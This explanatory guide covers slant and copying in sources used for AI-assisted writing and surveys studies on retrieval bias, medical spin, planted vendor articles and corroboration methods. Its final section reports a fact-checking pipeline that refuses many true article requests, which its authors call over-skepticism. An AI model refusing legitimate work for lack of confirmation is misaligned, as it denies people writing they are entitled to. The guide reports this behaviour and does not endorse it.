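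These labels are rough. When five people judged each of 594 one-sided facts, they agreed only moderately (0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the detector agreed with their combined verdict about as well as they agreed with each other. Everyone called "President Trump supports anti-immigrant policies" biased, which suggests that some labels reflect loaded wording as well as the choice of facts.

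A system under test receives all three articles and writes one answer, which the researchers split into facts in the same way. They calculate three measures:

- *Coverage* = neutral reference facts in the answer ÷ all neutral reference facts
- *BiasRatio* = biased reference facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer
- *Per-stance bias* = one side's biased facts in the answer ÷ all of that side's biased facts

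The neutral facts include those that several sides share, with duplicates counted once.

Suppose three newspapers report a council vote to extend the Harwick tram, and their articles contain ten neutral facts between them. The left-leaning paper adds two biased facts, including that the main opponent of the extension owns a car dealership. The right-leaning paper also adds two, including that the new route passes the council leader's house. The center paper adds one. A model writes an answer with eight facts, six of them neutral and the other two the right-leaning paper's biased facts. An editor then cuts the answer in half.

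| | Full answer | Half-length answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral facts | 6 | 3 |
| Biased facts from the right | 2 | 1 |
| Coverage | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 | 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30 |
| BiasRatio | 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Right bias | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.00 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| Left bias and center bias | 0 | 0 |

Every fact in both answers is true, and a quarter of each answer is slanted towards one side.

### Every side's slant gets through

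All the models in the test repeated biased facts. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, had the lowest BiasRatio at 0.076, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. It still repeated 55% of the left's biased facts, 57% of the center's and 60% of the right's. It included a smaller share of the neutral facts, about 48%, so there is no sign that it filtered out the biased ones.

The evidence that models favour one side is much weaker. Four models repeated the right's biased facts more often than the center's, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval for each difference included zero. Regenerating the answers could change a per-stance score by as much as 7 points. On a subset of 500 questions, the pattern did not hold for every model. These numbers don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the systems "selectively amplify bias from certain political leanings".

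Larger models did no better on the same 500 questions:

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | Left bias | Right bias | Center bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.387 | 0.115 | 0.463 | 0.558 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.373 | 0.090 | 0.543 | 0.617 | 0.656 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.359 | 0.118 | 0.411 | 0.457 | 0.474 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.379 | 0.120 | 0.463 | 0.539 | 0.505 |

Each per-stance score has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so several of the increases are uncertain on their own. But all six changes were increases, while Coverage hardly changed. The largest model tested has 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so today's leading models may behave differently. The articles were also short excerpts of American political news, averaging 87 words.

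### Four remedies that removed the wrong facts

The study tested four ways of reducing the bias. Two changed only the prompt. One added a brief instruction to be neutral, and the other defined left, center and right reporting and asked for balance. The other two retrained the model on pairs of answers in which one was less biased. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model directly to favour the better answer in each pair, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score answers. Despite RLHF's name, the pairs came from bias scores, not human ratings.

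| Llama-2-7B | Coverage | BiasRatio | Left bias | Right bias | Center bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.579 | 0.517 |
| Definitions and balance | 0.437 | 0.070 | 0.590 | 0.552 | 0.526 |
| Neutrality instruction | 0.437 | 0.067 | 0.589 | 0.586 | 0.553 |
| RLHF | 0.404 | 0.064 | 0.577 | 0.623 | 0.667 |
| DPO | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.574 | 0.609 | 0.627 |

DPO cut the BiasRatio by two-thirds, but the Coverage column shows that the model also lost half of its neutral facts. The researchers conclude that the remedies worked mostly by making the model say less. DPO could plausibly teach this. The training favoured answers that repeated fewer biased facts and did nothing to protect the neutral ones, so a model could satisfy that preference by leaving things out.

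Shorter answers cannot be the whole explanation, though. As the tram example shows, cutting an answer evenly leaves its BiasRatio unchanged. Cutting the biased facts first would lower the per-stance scores, but all three rose under DPO. If the model repeated at least as many biased facts as before, and their share of the answer fell to a third of what it had been, its answers should have contained about three times as many facts, but they contained fewer. The scores are averages that leave out questions where a side had no biased facts, but this seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Whatever the cause, the model lost half of the useful content under DPO and did not learn to leave out the slanted part.

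The prompts had little effect. For Qwen2-7B, the definitions lowered all three per-stance scores by 2 to 5 points, within the margin of error, and Coverage fell from 0.540 to 0.448. Adding one more web passage on the subject lowered Llama's BiasRatio to 0.066, about as much as the neutrality instruction did, without lowering Coverage. An author with time for only one measure would probably do better to look for another source than to ask the model to be neutral.

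PoliFrameQA always supplies one article from each side. In ordinary use a search tool chooses, and it can have a lean of its own. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied the embedder, a small model that turns texts into numbers so that a program can find documents close in meaning to a question. They scored political lean from −1 (always liberal) to 1 (always conservative). On controversial questions, a standard embedder scored −0.43. When they retrained it to lean by different amounts, the answers followed in a straight line:

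*lean of the answers = s × lean of the embedder + the model's own lean + noise*

Here *s* is how strongly a given model responds to the search results. If *s* were 0.4, moving the embedder's lean from −0.43 to 0 would shift the answers by about 0.17. Because the models also leaned, neutral answers usually required an embedder that leaned the opposite way. Most writers can't retrain a search tool, but they can search separately for each side's best account and combine the results themselves.

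### Borrowed language

Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, looked at whether an outlook carries over from source documents to a language model's answers. They collected 1,117 academic articles about COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022, roughly a tenth of which promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. They used a statistical method to find groups of word pairs that tend to occur in the same articles. An expert then read the most typical articles in each group and named the outlook they expressed, such as "Disputed Treatments".

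Four models answered questions with and without passages from the most typical articles. The passages raised the answers' average similarity to the disputed-treatment articles from 0.80 to 0.87 in meaning, where 1 is identical, and from 0.66 to 0.72 in vocabulary. They also raised similarity for most of the other outlooks.

That is weak evidence that the models adopted an ideology. The standard prompt told them to use only the passages, so a faithful answer was bound to resemble them. The scores also cannot reliably separate an answer that endorses a drug from one that reports the claims made for it, because both use much the same words. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which differences were statistically significant.)

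In the paper's clearest example, the slant came from the prompt, with no documents supplied. Asked about hydroxychloroquine combined with an antibiotic, Gemini 2.0 answered that rigorous trials had found no significant benefit. When the prompt included a description of the disputed-treatment articles' outlook and an instruction to reflect it, Gemini wrote that the combination "has shown promise". A client's brief or a list of key messages can have the same effect, so an author should check the instructions for slant as well as the sources.

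A follow-up by Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Answers resembled the source articles least at the lowest setting, 0.1. With prompts that described the outlook, the resemblance peaked at 0.5, and with ordinary prompts it kept rising up to 0.9. These effects were statistically significant but small, so lowering the temperature does little to keep a source's slant out of the answers. Qwen2.5, the model that followed its sources most closely, scored above 0.85 for similarity in meaning at every temperature and peaked at 0.864.

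In another test, GPT-4o-mini received the outlook along with an instruction to stay neutral and not reflect it. Its answers then borrowed less from the outlook, but the drop was largest for vocabulary and smallest for meaning. An instruction like this may make a draft's wording calmer while leaving much of the source's argument in place, which would make the slant harder to notice.

### Spin in medical abstracts

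Medical researchers have studied slanted reporting for decades. They call it spin, which means presenting a result as better than the evidence warrants. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* gives the example of a report that stresses secondary end points when the trial failed on its primary one, the main result it set out to measure. Other kinds of spin include claiming a cause that the data do not establish and extending a result to patients outside the trial. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, cite audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts from trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* reports possible or probable spin in 44.6% of 663 abstracts.

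Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether spin in abstracts misleads language models. They used 30 abstracts whose wording suggested that a cancer treatment was beneficial, although the trials had found no significant benefit on any primary outcome. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract to remove the spin. In one breast cancer trial, the disease progressed at a similar rate under both treatments. The original abstract called the new treatment "at least as effective" as the other, while the rewritten abstract called it "not more effective".

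Twenty-two models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin raised their ratings by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians and researchers in an earlier study. Part of the models' increase may be a reasonable response to extra information, since some rewritten abstracts included results that the originals had left out. However, the human experts read the same pairs of abstracts, and their ratings rose less.

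Models that were good at detecting spin, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, still rated treatments higher when the abstract was spun. The models also carried the spin into summaries for lay readers. Three models that judged those summaries rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract. No human readers took part in that comparison, and all the models are now old.

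The best remedy was a single prompt that asked the models to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment. This cut the gap from 3.38 points to 1.14, while telling the models the correct verdict on spin cut it to 1.94. The combined prompt helped less on 150 abstracts from other medical fields, where GPT-4o had removed the spin. The gap there was 1.99 at first, the correct verdict reduced it to 1.05, and the models' own earlier verdicts made no difference. Still, the combined request adds only one sentence to the prompt. An author can ask the model to state the trial's primary outcome and whether the difference was significant before it writes a summary.

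Comparing a paper with the trial's original plan catches spin that is invisible in the abstract. If a trial set out to measure pain severity and the range of motion of the knee, and the paper reports only pain, it has left out half of the main outcome. Ajdovec and colleagues had three small models vote on whether planned and reported outcomes matched. The vote was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, but always answering "different" would have been right for about 79%. For a study that matters to the draft, it is safer to open the trial's registration and compare the outcomes by eye.

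Abstracts can also mislead without any spin in this strict sense. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, from agronomy to healthcare, the claim was weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference. The test used one model and one publisher, but it takes little effort to give a model the discussion and limitations as well as the abstract, or to tell it to use the most cautious version of a claim in the article.

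### Vendors and sponsors

Companies now pay for generative engine optimization, a service meant to get their claims into AI answers. In the Chinese operation that *GEOHunter* (2026) describes, a vendor writes promotional articles for its clients and publishes them through accounts it controls on platforms that AI assistants search. Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages the assistants cited came from this network, depending on how strict the criteria for attribution were. The answers repeated the network's claims. They named its clients in 52% of cases, compared with 68% for well-known market leaders. These figures don't show how often the clients would have appeared without the articles.

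An audit cited in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that AI search engines strongly prefer third-party media to companies' own pages, but an article from a vendor's network can pass for third-party coverage. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes labeling AI answers when signs such as sponsorship tags or links that earn a commission point to a commercial connection in their evidence. Writers can look for the same signs. A paid article that discloses nothing will have none, and then the best clue may be that several pages praise one product in similar terms.

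Sponsors can influence research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times more likely to reach favourable conclusions than studies without industry money. This does not prove that the money changed the results, since companies may fund the studies they expect to go well. Either way, a collection of sponsored studies will lean towards the sponsors. The reference material should list the funder next to each finding, so that the model can name the funder in the draft and the author can see when one side has paid for all the evidence.

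### Asking a model to make the text neutral

Another option is to accept a slanted draft and have a model neutralize it. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Wikipedia's rule on neutral point of view. Three models from 2023 and 2024 had to distinguish passages that editors had flagged as biased from the editors' corrected versions. The best combination of model and prompt was right about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding Wikipedia's own guidelines to the prompt made no significant difference.

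The models relied heavily on strong adjectives and other loaded words. GPT-4, for example, flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. The sentence accurately described the advertisement, and removing "hypocrite" would have made it less informative.

GPT-4 did better at rewriting passages that editors had already flagged. It removed 79% of the words the editors removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. It made about 14 word changes per passage, compared with the editors' four, and added more words than it deleted, while the editors mostly deleted. Telling it to change only what was necessary helped somewhat. In the setup without a separate critique step, this instruction raised the share of its removals that matched the editors' from 37% to 47%, but lowered the share of the editors' removals that it made from 77% to 67%.

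In a blind comparison, 147 members of the public judged GPT-4's version more neutral than the Wikipedia editors' version about 70% of the time. They may have been responding partly to its smoother style, and in some cases they may have been right. For example, one text said that a herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", while one of GPT-4's versions had "claims to treat".

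The extra changes are a problem in a cited draft because each added word might introduce a claim that is not in the source. It is better to have the model list loaded phrases and suggest deletions, then let the author decide. More importantly, the experiment covered only biased language. A neutral rewrite of the Harwick paragraph would keep the delay and the tax dispute but still omit the budget.

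### Comparing the facts before drafting

The evidence points to doing this work before the model writes. None of the studies tested the following procedure as a whole, although PoliFrameQA uses its central step to measure bias.

The author begins by listing everyone with an interest in the subject, including people who have written nothing. For the Harwick tram, these might be the operator, the building firm, the council, local shopkeepers and drivers. Next to each source, the author notes which of these parties wrote or paid for it (the earlier section on choosing sources covers how to find out). If no source in the folder gives an important party's view, the author searches for one next.

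The model then lists the facts in each source that bear on the draft's question, one source at a time and in separate conversations, so that one account does not colour the list from another. Putting the lists side by side shows what each source omits:

| Fact | Operator's press release | City audit | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9,000 passengers a day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Construction ran eleven months late | No | Yes | Yes |
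| The project came in under budget | Yes | Yes | No |
| Car traffic fell by a fifth | Yes | No, it found no measurable change | Only that it may have fallen |
| The firm's head settled a tax dispute in 2011 | No | No | Yes |

The operator left out the delay and the newspaper left out the budget, so a fair draft needs both. Only the newspaper mentions the tax dispute. A fact that appears in only one source may still be important, and investigative reporting often starts with one, so the author should ask what the reader would misunderstand without it. If the dispute had nothing to do with the tram, the author can leave it out without misleading the reader.

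A model can do most of the listing. In PoliFrameQA, the program that matched facts between sides agreed with people 83.7% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. The 83.7% covers only cases on which both people had agreed. A person also checked 50 of the extracted facts and found support for 88% of them in the source text, so the writer needs to look up any fact that will decide the draft's balance.

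Comparing sources cannot reveal a fact that all of them leave out. To find such facts, the author can ask the model what a well-informed critic of each source would say is missing, and treat its answers as things to search for, not as facts. For a drug trial, the missing fact may be in the registration or a regulator's review, and for a product it may be in an independent test. The author then gives the model the agreed list of facts and asks for a draft that uses all of them. Making the list first also helps because a slanted draft can influence the person editing it, as a later section explains.

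### False balance

Presenting all sides together can make the weak ones look stronger than they are. An article that gave half its space to the case for hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment and half to the trials that found no benefit would leave readers thinking that doctors were evenly divided, even if it described both accurately. A prompt that asks for "a balanced view" can cause the same mistake, as can a search tool tuned to balance liberal and conservative answers.

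The objection is right that the sides should not automatically get equal space, but the comparison does not require that. The author needs to know each side's best facts to decide how much space it deserves, which is sometimes a single clause. Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, as Ashkinaze and colleagues describe it, editors should cover views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. That is a useful default for an author who cannot judge the evidence directly. But prominence is a poor guide when eight local sites have rewritten one press release or a vendor has planted the articles, and a well-supported new finding may not yet be prominent.

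Writers should weigh competing claims by the evidence for them when that evidence is available. If the audit counted cars before and after the tram opened and the operator offers no counts, the draft can say, "A city audit found no measurable change in car traffic. The operator says traffic fell by a fifth but has published no counts." The operator gets only one sentence, and the reader can see why. A writer's own leanings can still affect this judgment, but a reader who knows the reasons for it can disagree.

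Traffic counts cannot settle whether the tram was worth the money, because people who accept every figure may still disagree about how much a city should spend on public transport. The draft should give the main positions on that question, who holds them, and their supporters' best reasons, but it should not support any position with a fall in traffic that the audit did not find.

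## Corroborating the claims that matter

In the Harwick folder, the claim that the tram cut car traffic by a fifth appears in the operator's press release and its eight rewrites. A mistake in the release would appear in all nine documents, so the rewrites add no evidence. To corroborate the figure, a writer needs evidence that would be different if the operator were wrong, such as the city's own traffic counts.

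### What a second source adds

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before any sources are checked, and each source is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A source is then four times as likely to support the claim if it is true (80%) as if it is false (20%). If the sources make their mistakes independently, each one that supports the claim multiplies the odds in its favour by four.

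| Reports supporting the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent | 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three independent | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| One original and two copies | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The copies add nothing because they repeat the original whether it is right or wrong.

Often a writer can't tell whether the second report is a copy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is:

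- If the claim is true, the first source supports it with probability 0.8. The second agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Both support the claim with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
- If the claim is false, the first source supports it with probability 0.2. The second agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Both support the claim with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The odds are 0.72 to 0.12, or 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The doubtful second source adds six percentage points, while an independent one would add 14.

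Counting copies as independent reports causes a larger error when another source disagrees. If three reports support a claim and one independent report opposes it, treating all four as independent gives odds of 64 ÷ 4 = 16 to 1 that the claim is true, or 94%. If the three are copies of one report, the odds are 4 ÷ 4 = 1 to 1, or 50%.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. If a question has ten equally likely wrong answers, two independent sources will rarely choose the same one, and their agreement raises the probability that their answer is right from 80% to 99.4%. But wrong answers are seldom equally likely. If the city had originally planned to open the tram in March, two reporters could both wrongly give March as the opening date without copying each other.

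Many related reports are only partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide in artificial problems where each report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source provided as much evidence as three independent reports if their errors were uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation was 0.3, 1.3 if it was 0.6, and one if the reports were copies.

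A blanket instruction to count each source once can therefore discard evidence. When the errors were unrelated and the prompt explained this, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability almost exactly. When told to count each source once, both did so in all 744 cases, and their typical error rose to about 21 percentage points. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. It is safer to delete the copies and tell the model how the remaining reports are related.

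### Signs of copying

Even correct answers often cite copied sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that an automatic checker had passed as correct. Of these, 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to the same piece of evidence.

Shared wording is the easiest sign of copying to spot. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (*Copies Are Not Confirmations*, 2026) used a program to match news articles across outlets by shared five-word sequences, then sorted 150 of the matched pairs. Of the 123 real matches, 52 were news agency stories, 40 were articles shared between titles with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, eight reproduced a press release and one came from an aggregator. An agency credit at the top of a story, or the same company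 name at the foot of two websites, can therefore reveal a copy before anyone compares the text.

The program recognised 92% of reprints with the agency credit, first line and final third removed, but none of the rewrites that three language models made of 200 articles. Rewriting changes names and numbers less than it changes sentences, so the researchers also measured how many of the names, numbers and quotations in the later article were missing from the earlier one. If fewer than 40% were new, they counted the later article as a copy. This test detected 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it detected only 11 of 63 pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. A local reporter may interview a passenger and still take the traffic figure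 from the press release. The writer therefore has to ask where the claim came from, even if the rest of the article is original.

Dates help show which page came first. If eight stories appear within a day of a press release and none contains a fact about traffic that predates it, the release is probably their origin. An archived copy is better evidence of when a page was published than the date the page displays.

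Following the links or credits back from several sources often leads to the same document. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) distinguishes between several sources copying one source and a chain in which each source copies the one before. A chain can also form a circle, as when an encyclopedia cites a newspaper that took the fact from the encyclopedia. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of research agents, calls it citation laundering when an agent treats such a chain as several first-hand reports.

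Academic papers can come from the same study without copying each other's text. One clinical trial may lead to several papers with different authors and titles, all describing the same patients. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical research, calls for linking all the reports of a study while keeping the useful information from each. A trial's registration number is usually the quickest way to find its reports.

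### Shared mistakes

A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared truth, and Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) calculated how much stronger in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Accurate sources often agree because a question usually has only one true answer, but it has many false ones, so independent sources rarely make the same mistake.

Suppose that sources are wrong 20% of the time and that each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources are both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and give the same wrong answer with probability 0.04 ÷ 100 = 0.0004. If one source copies 80% of its entries from the other, they share a mistake with probability of about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is 400 times higher. The same reasoning gives a factor for each kind of result:

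| Answers from two sources | Effect on the odds that one copied |
|---|---|
| The same true answer | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false answer | Multiplied by about 400 |
| Different answers | Divided by 5 |

If the initial probability of copying is 20%, three shared true answers raise it only to about 30%, but a single shared mistake raises it to 99%. The mistake has to be unusual, because many sources independently make common mistakes, such as giving an outdated job title.

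This creates a circular problem, because detecting the copying requires knowing which answers are false, and identifying the false answers requires knowing which sources copied. Dong and colleagues solve it by repetition. Their program estimates the chance of copying between each pair of sources, gives less weight to the votes of likely copiers, chooses the answer with the most votes and then recalculates the chances of copying. It stops when the chosen answers no longer change.

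In their example, five sources list where five computer scientists worked. Only source A is right about all five. D and E copied from C, and E added a mistake.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
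| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A simple majority vote gives the wrong employer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Discounting the copies corrects the answers for DeWitt and Halevy but leaves Carey's three possible employers almost tied. The program then gives more weight to sources that have been right elsewhere, which favours source A, and it selects Irvine.

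The researchers also tested the method on author listings for 1,263 books from 877 online bookshops, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. Majority voting was right for 71% of them. Accounting for copying raised this to 83%, also accounting for each shop's accuracy raised it to 87%, and treating similar spellings as partial agreement raised it to 89%. A majority vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right for 58%, so a shop's popularity was a poor guide to its accuracy.

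The calculation needs many answers from each source, so a writer can't run it on one sentence about a tram, but the principle still applies. If two articles misspell the architect's name in the same odd way, they probably have a common origin, and their agreement about the opening date is weak evidence that the date is correct.

### Checking one claim

The procedure for a claim that matters has five steps:

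1. State the claim exactly, with its numbers, dates, place and definitions.
2. Follow each source back to the place where the claim first appeared.
3. Read the original and compare it with the statement.
4. Look for independent evidence and for denials, corrections or criticism.
5. Keep the claim, qualify it or drop it.

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "One in five news articles is copied from another outlet" and cites two technology blogs.

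As written, the sentence covers all news articles in every language today. It also means that every article counted is the copy, not the original. Both blogs link to the paper by Metales and colleagues, so they count as one source.

The paper's finding is narrower: in a sample of 200,000 English-language articles published between 2017 and 2019, the researchers' program matched 37,705 (18.9%) with a near-identical article from another outlet. That count includes the originals. If each of the 12,243 groups of matched articles contains one original, 25,462 articles are copies, or 12.7% of the sample. But the sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so the program must have missed many articles whose match was outside the sample.

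The paper cites a 2008 study of British national newspapers, which found that most articles relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public relations material. The study is independent evidence that news outlets depend heavily on shared material, but it can't confirm the 18.9% because it measured something different. The closest thing to contrary evidence comes from the paper itself, where 27 of the 150 matched pairs that the researchers labelled shared only standard text such as login notices. Removing such text left the overall share at 18.9%, so this objection does little to weaken the finding.

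The sentence is wrong as drafted but worth keeping in a qualified form: "In a sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019, a program matched 18.9% with a near-identical article from another outlet." If the paper had been unavailable, the writer could have attributed the figure to the blogs or dropped it. Under the rule in *LaunderBench* for such cases, an agent may assert what it has observed or verified, must attribute a first-hand report to the person who made it, and must hedge a report that came through someone else.

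It is worth searching separately for denials by adding words such as "correction", "retracted" or "disputed" to the claim. A denial from someone with a stake in the claim proves little by itself, but it often shows which document or measurement would settle the matter.

### Two sources or one reliable publication

Under the two-source rule in journalism, a reporter doesn't publish a sensitive claim until two independent sources have confirmed it. The *Washington Post*'s reporting on the Watergate scandal made the rule famous. It is a custom with exceptions, and many newsrooms accept a single source if it is a court record or a named official speaking about their own decision.

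Wikipedia, whose editors summarise published work, requires a citation to a reliable published source for any statement that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. One source is often enough, but exceptional claims need several high-quality ones. Editors must leave out an allegation against a public figure if they can't find multiple reliable third-party sources for it. They also may not use their own interviews or unpublished documents, because readers could not check them.

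The methods differ because a reporter can question sources and a Wikipedia editor usually can't. A reporter who asks "How do you know?" can discover that the second source heard the story from the first, so the reporter's method is better at exposing a shared origin. A Wikipedia editor relies instead on the publisher having checked. Any reader can check the editor's citations, but several reliable newspapers may have printed the same agency story, so an editor who counts newspapers can still overcount the evidence.

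Someone who uses a language model to write from documents is in the editor's position, but the model may also have chosen the documents. For an ordinary fact, the original record or one reliable publication is enough. If a claim could harm someone or the main argument depends on it, the writer should follow the reporter's rule and trace it to two separate origins, then cite both so that readers can check.

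### Choosing which claims to check

A draft may contain 60 factual claims. If each check takes 15 minutes, a writer with two hours can check only eight. Three questions help the writer choose which eight.

*What happens if the claim is wrong?* A wrong drug dose could injure a reader, and a false accusation could ruin someone's reputation. In the Harwick draft, the tax dispute ranks highest on this test because it concerns a particular person. Getting the opening month wrong would embarrass the writer but probably harm nobody.

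*How surprising is it?* A surprising claim needs more evidence because it starts with lower odds. Suppose a claim initially has a 1% chance of being true and the sources are again right 80% of the time. One supporting report raises the probability to about 4%, two independent reports to 14% and three to 39%. This is the reasoning behind Wikipedia's rule on exceptional claims. (Specific details can be an exception. A newspaper that prints a winning lottery number is believable despite the long odds, because it was very unlikely to print that particular number by mistake.)

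*How much of the text rests on it?* One way to tell is to delete the claim and see what else has to change. If the draft uses the figure of 9,000 daily passengers to calculate a subsidy per journey, then compares that with bus subsidies, an error in the passenger count makes the subsidy and the comparison wrong too. An error in the length of the construction delay may affect only the sentence that states it.

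The traffic figure scores highly on all three. A city might build a second line because of it, a fall of a fifth is a large effect for one tram line, and the article's main argument depends on it. Claims that take less than a minute to confirm, such as the spelling of a name, are worth checking whatever their rank.

Checking a few claims at random also helps, because writers tend to overlook dull mistakes. But even if ten randomly chosen claims all prove correct, as many as a quarter of the claims in a long text could plausibly still be wrong.

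### MIRAGE

Some systems compare sources automatically before the model writes. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents one for long answers based on web passages. The system relies on the assumption that true claims recur across sources while false ones contradict each other.

For each question, the system takes 20 retrieved passages and treats every sentence as a claim. It pairs sentences from different passages that share many words, and a small language model classifies each pair as support, contradiction or neither. The result is a graph whose points are claims and whose links are support or contradiction. The system also searches for evidence against up to eight of the leading claims.

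Each claim gets a score:

*score = log(1 + number of supporting claims) + 0.5 × trust in the website + 0.3 × match with the question*

The first supporting claim adds 0.69 to the score. Trust ranges from 0.2 for forums to 0.9 for Wikipedia, but moving from the least to the most trusted site adds only 0.35, so agreement counts for more than reputation. The system then removes claims one by one if that leaves a better-supported, less contradictory set.

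Finally, the system uses the retrieved material only if the remaining claims come from at least two web domains and no more than 98% of the links between claims are contradictions. The model then writes from those claims alone. If the claims fail either test, the system blocks the material and prompts the model to answer from stored knowledge and state its uncertainty.

To test the system, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini insert errors into accurate passages. The scores below, from 0 to 100, reflect both how many of an answer's claims web evidence supports and how much the answer covers.

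| Passages | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with MIRAGE | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini with MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | – | 70.3 | – |
| All accurate | 85.3 | 87.6 | 82.7 | 83.6 |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 | 54.4 | 80.5 |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 | 37.7 | 73.7 |

MIRAGE used the retrieved material for 87.2% of questions when all the passages were accurate, 48.6% when half were altered, and none when all were altered. In the last case, MIRAGE helped by keeping the false passages away from the model. Its small lead over answers written without passages may come from the more cautious prompt.

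The test suited the system's assumption because GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately, so the errors rarely reinforced each other. One passage might give the wrong birthplace and another the wrong year. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that false claims repeated across sources could look trustworthy, but they did not test this.

When every passage was altered, removing the two-domain rule lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 26.5%, while removing the limit on contradictions lowered it by only 4.9%. But two domains can carry the same source, so a news agency story printed by two newspapers would satisfy the rule. The system also groups all passages without a web address under a single "unknown" domain, so if the altered passages did not keep the originals' addresses, they would have failed the rule for that reason alone.

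Blocking works best on familiar subjects, because the model then relies on what it learned in training. On an obscure subject, the writer should respond to a block by looking for better sources.

Zhao and colleagues test for independence more directly. Their grading model checks whether a central claim has a relevant citation, then whether it has at least two, and then whether those two have different origins. It moves on to conflicting evidence only if the answer passes all three checks. When the researchers used these grades to train a search assistant, the share of answers that passed the independence test and correctly recognised whether their sources conflicted rose from 19.1% to 40.2%, though the grades do not measure whether an answer is true.

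### Checking a premise before writing

A request can itself contain a false claim. Someone who asks for an article on "two cases of Marburg virus in Nepal" supplies the main claim before the model has read any source. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) collected 440 requests for articles based on false claims and 400 based on true ones, in eight languages, and tested a check that runs before the writing starts.

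The system turns the request into a short search query, retrieves five web documents and removes those from unreliable sites. A language model then checks whether the remaining documents support the claim. The system writes the article if they do and refuses if they contradict it.

With the check, Llama 3.3 70B wrote false articles up to 53% less often. But the check also blocked many true articles, which the model had almost always written without it. Khan and colleagues call this "over-skepticism". The system tended to label a claim false when it found no clear confirmation, even if nothing contradicted the claim. It was most accurate on claims about the United States, and often did better when it searched in the language of the country concerned. Its accuracy stayed low in Igbo, which has few web pages.

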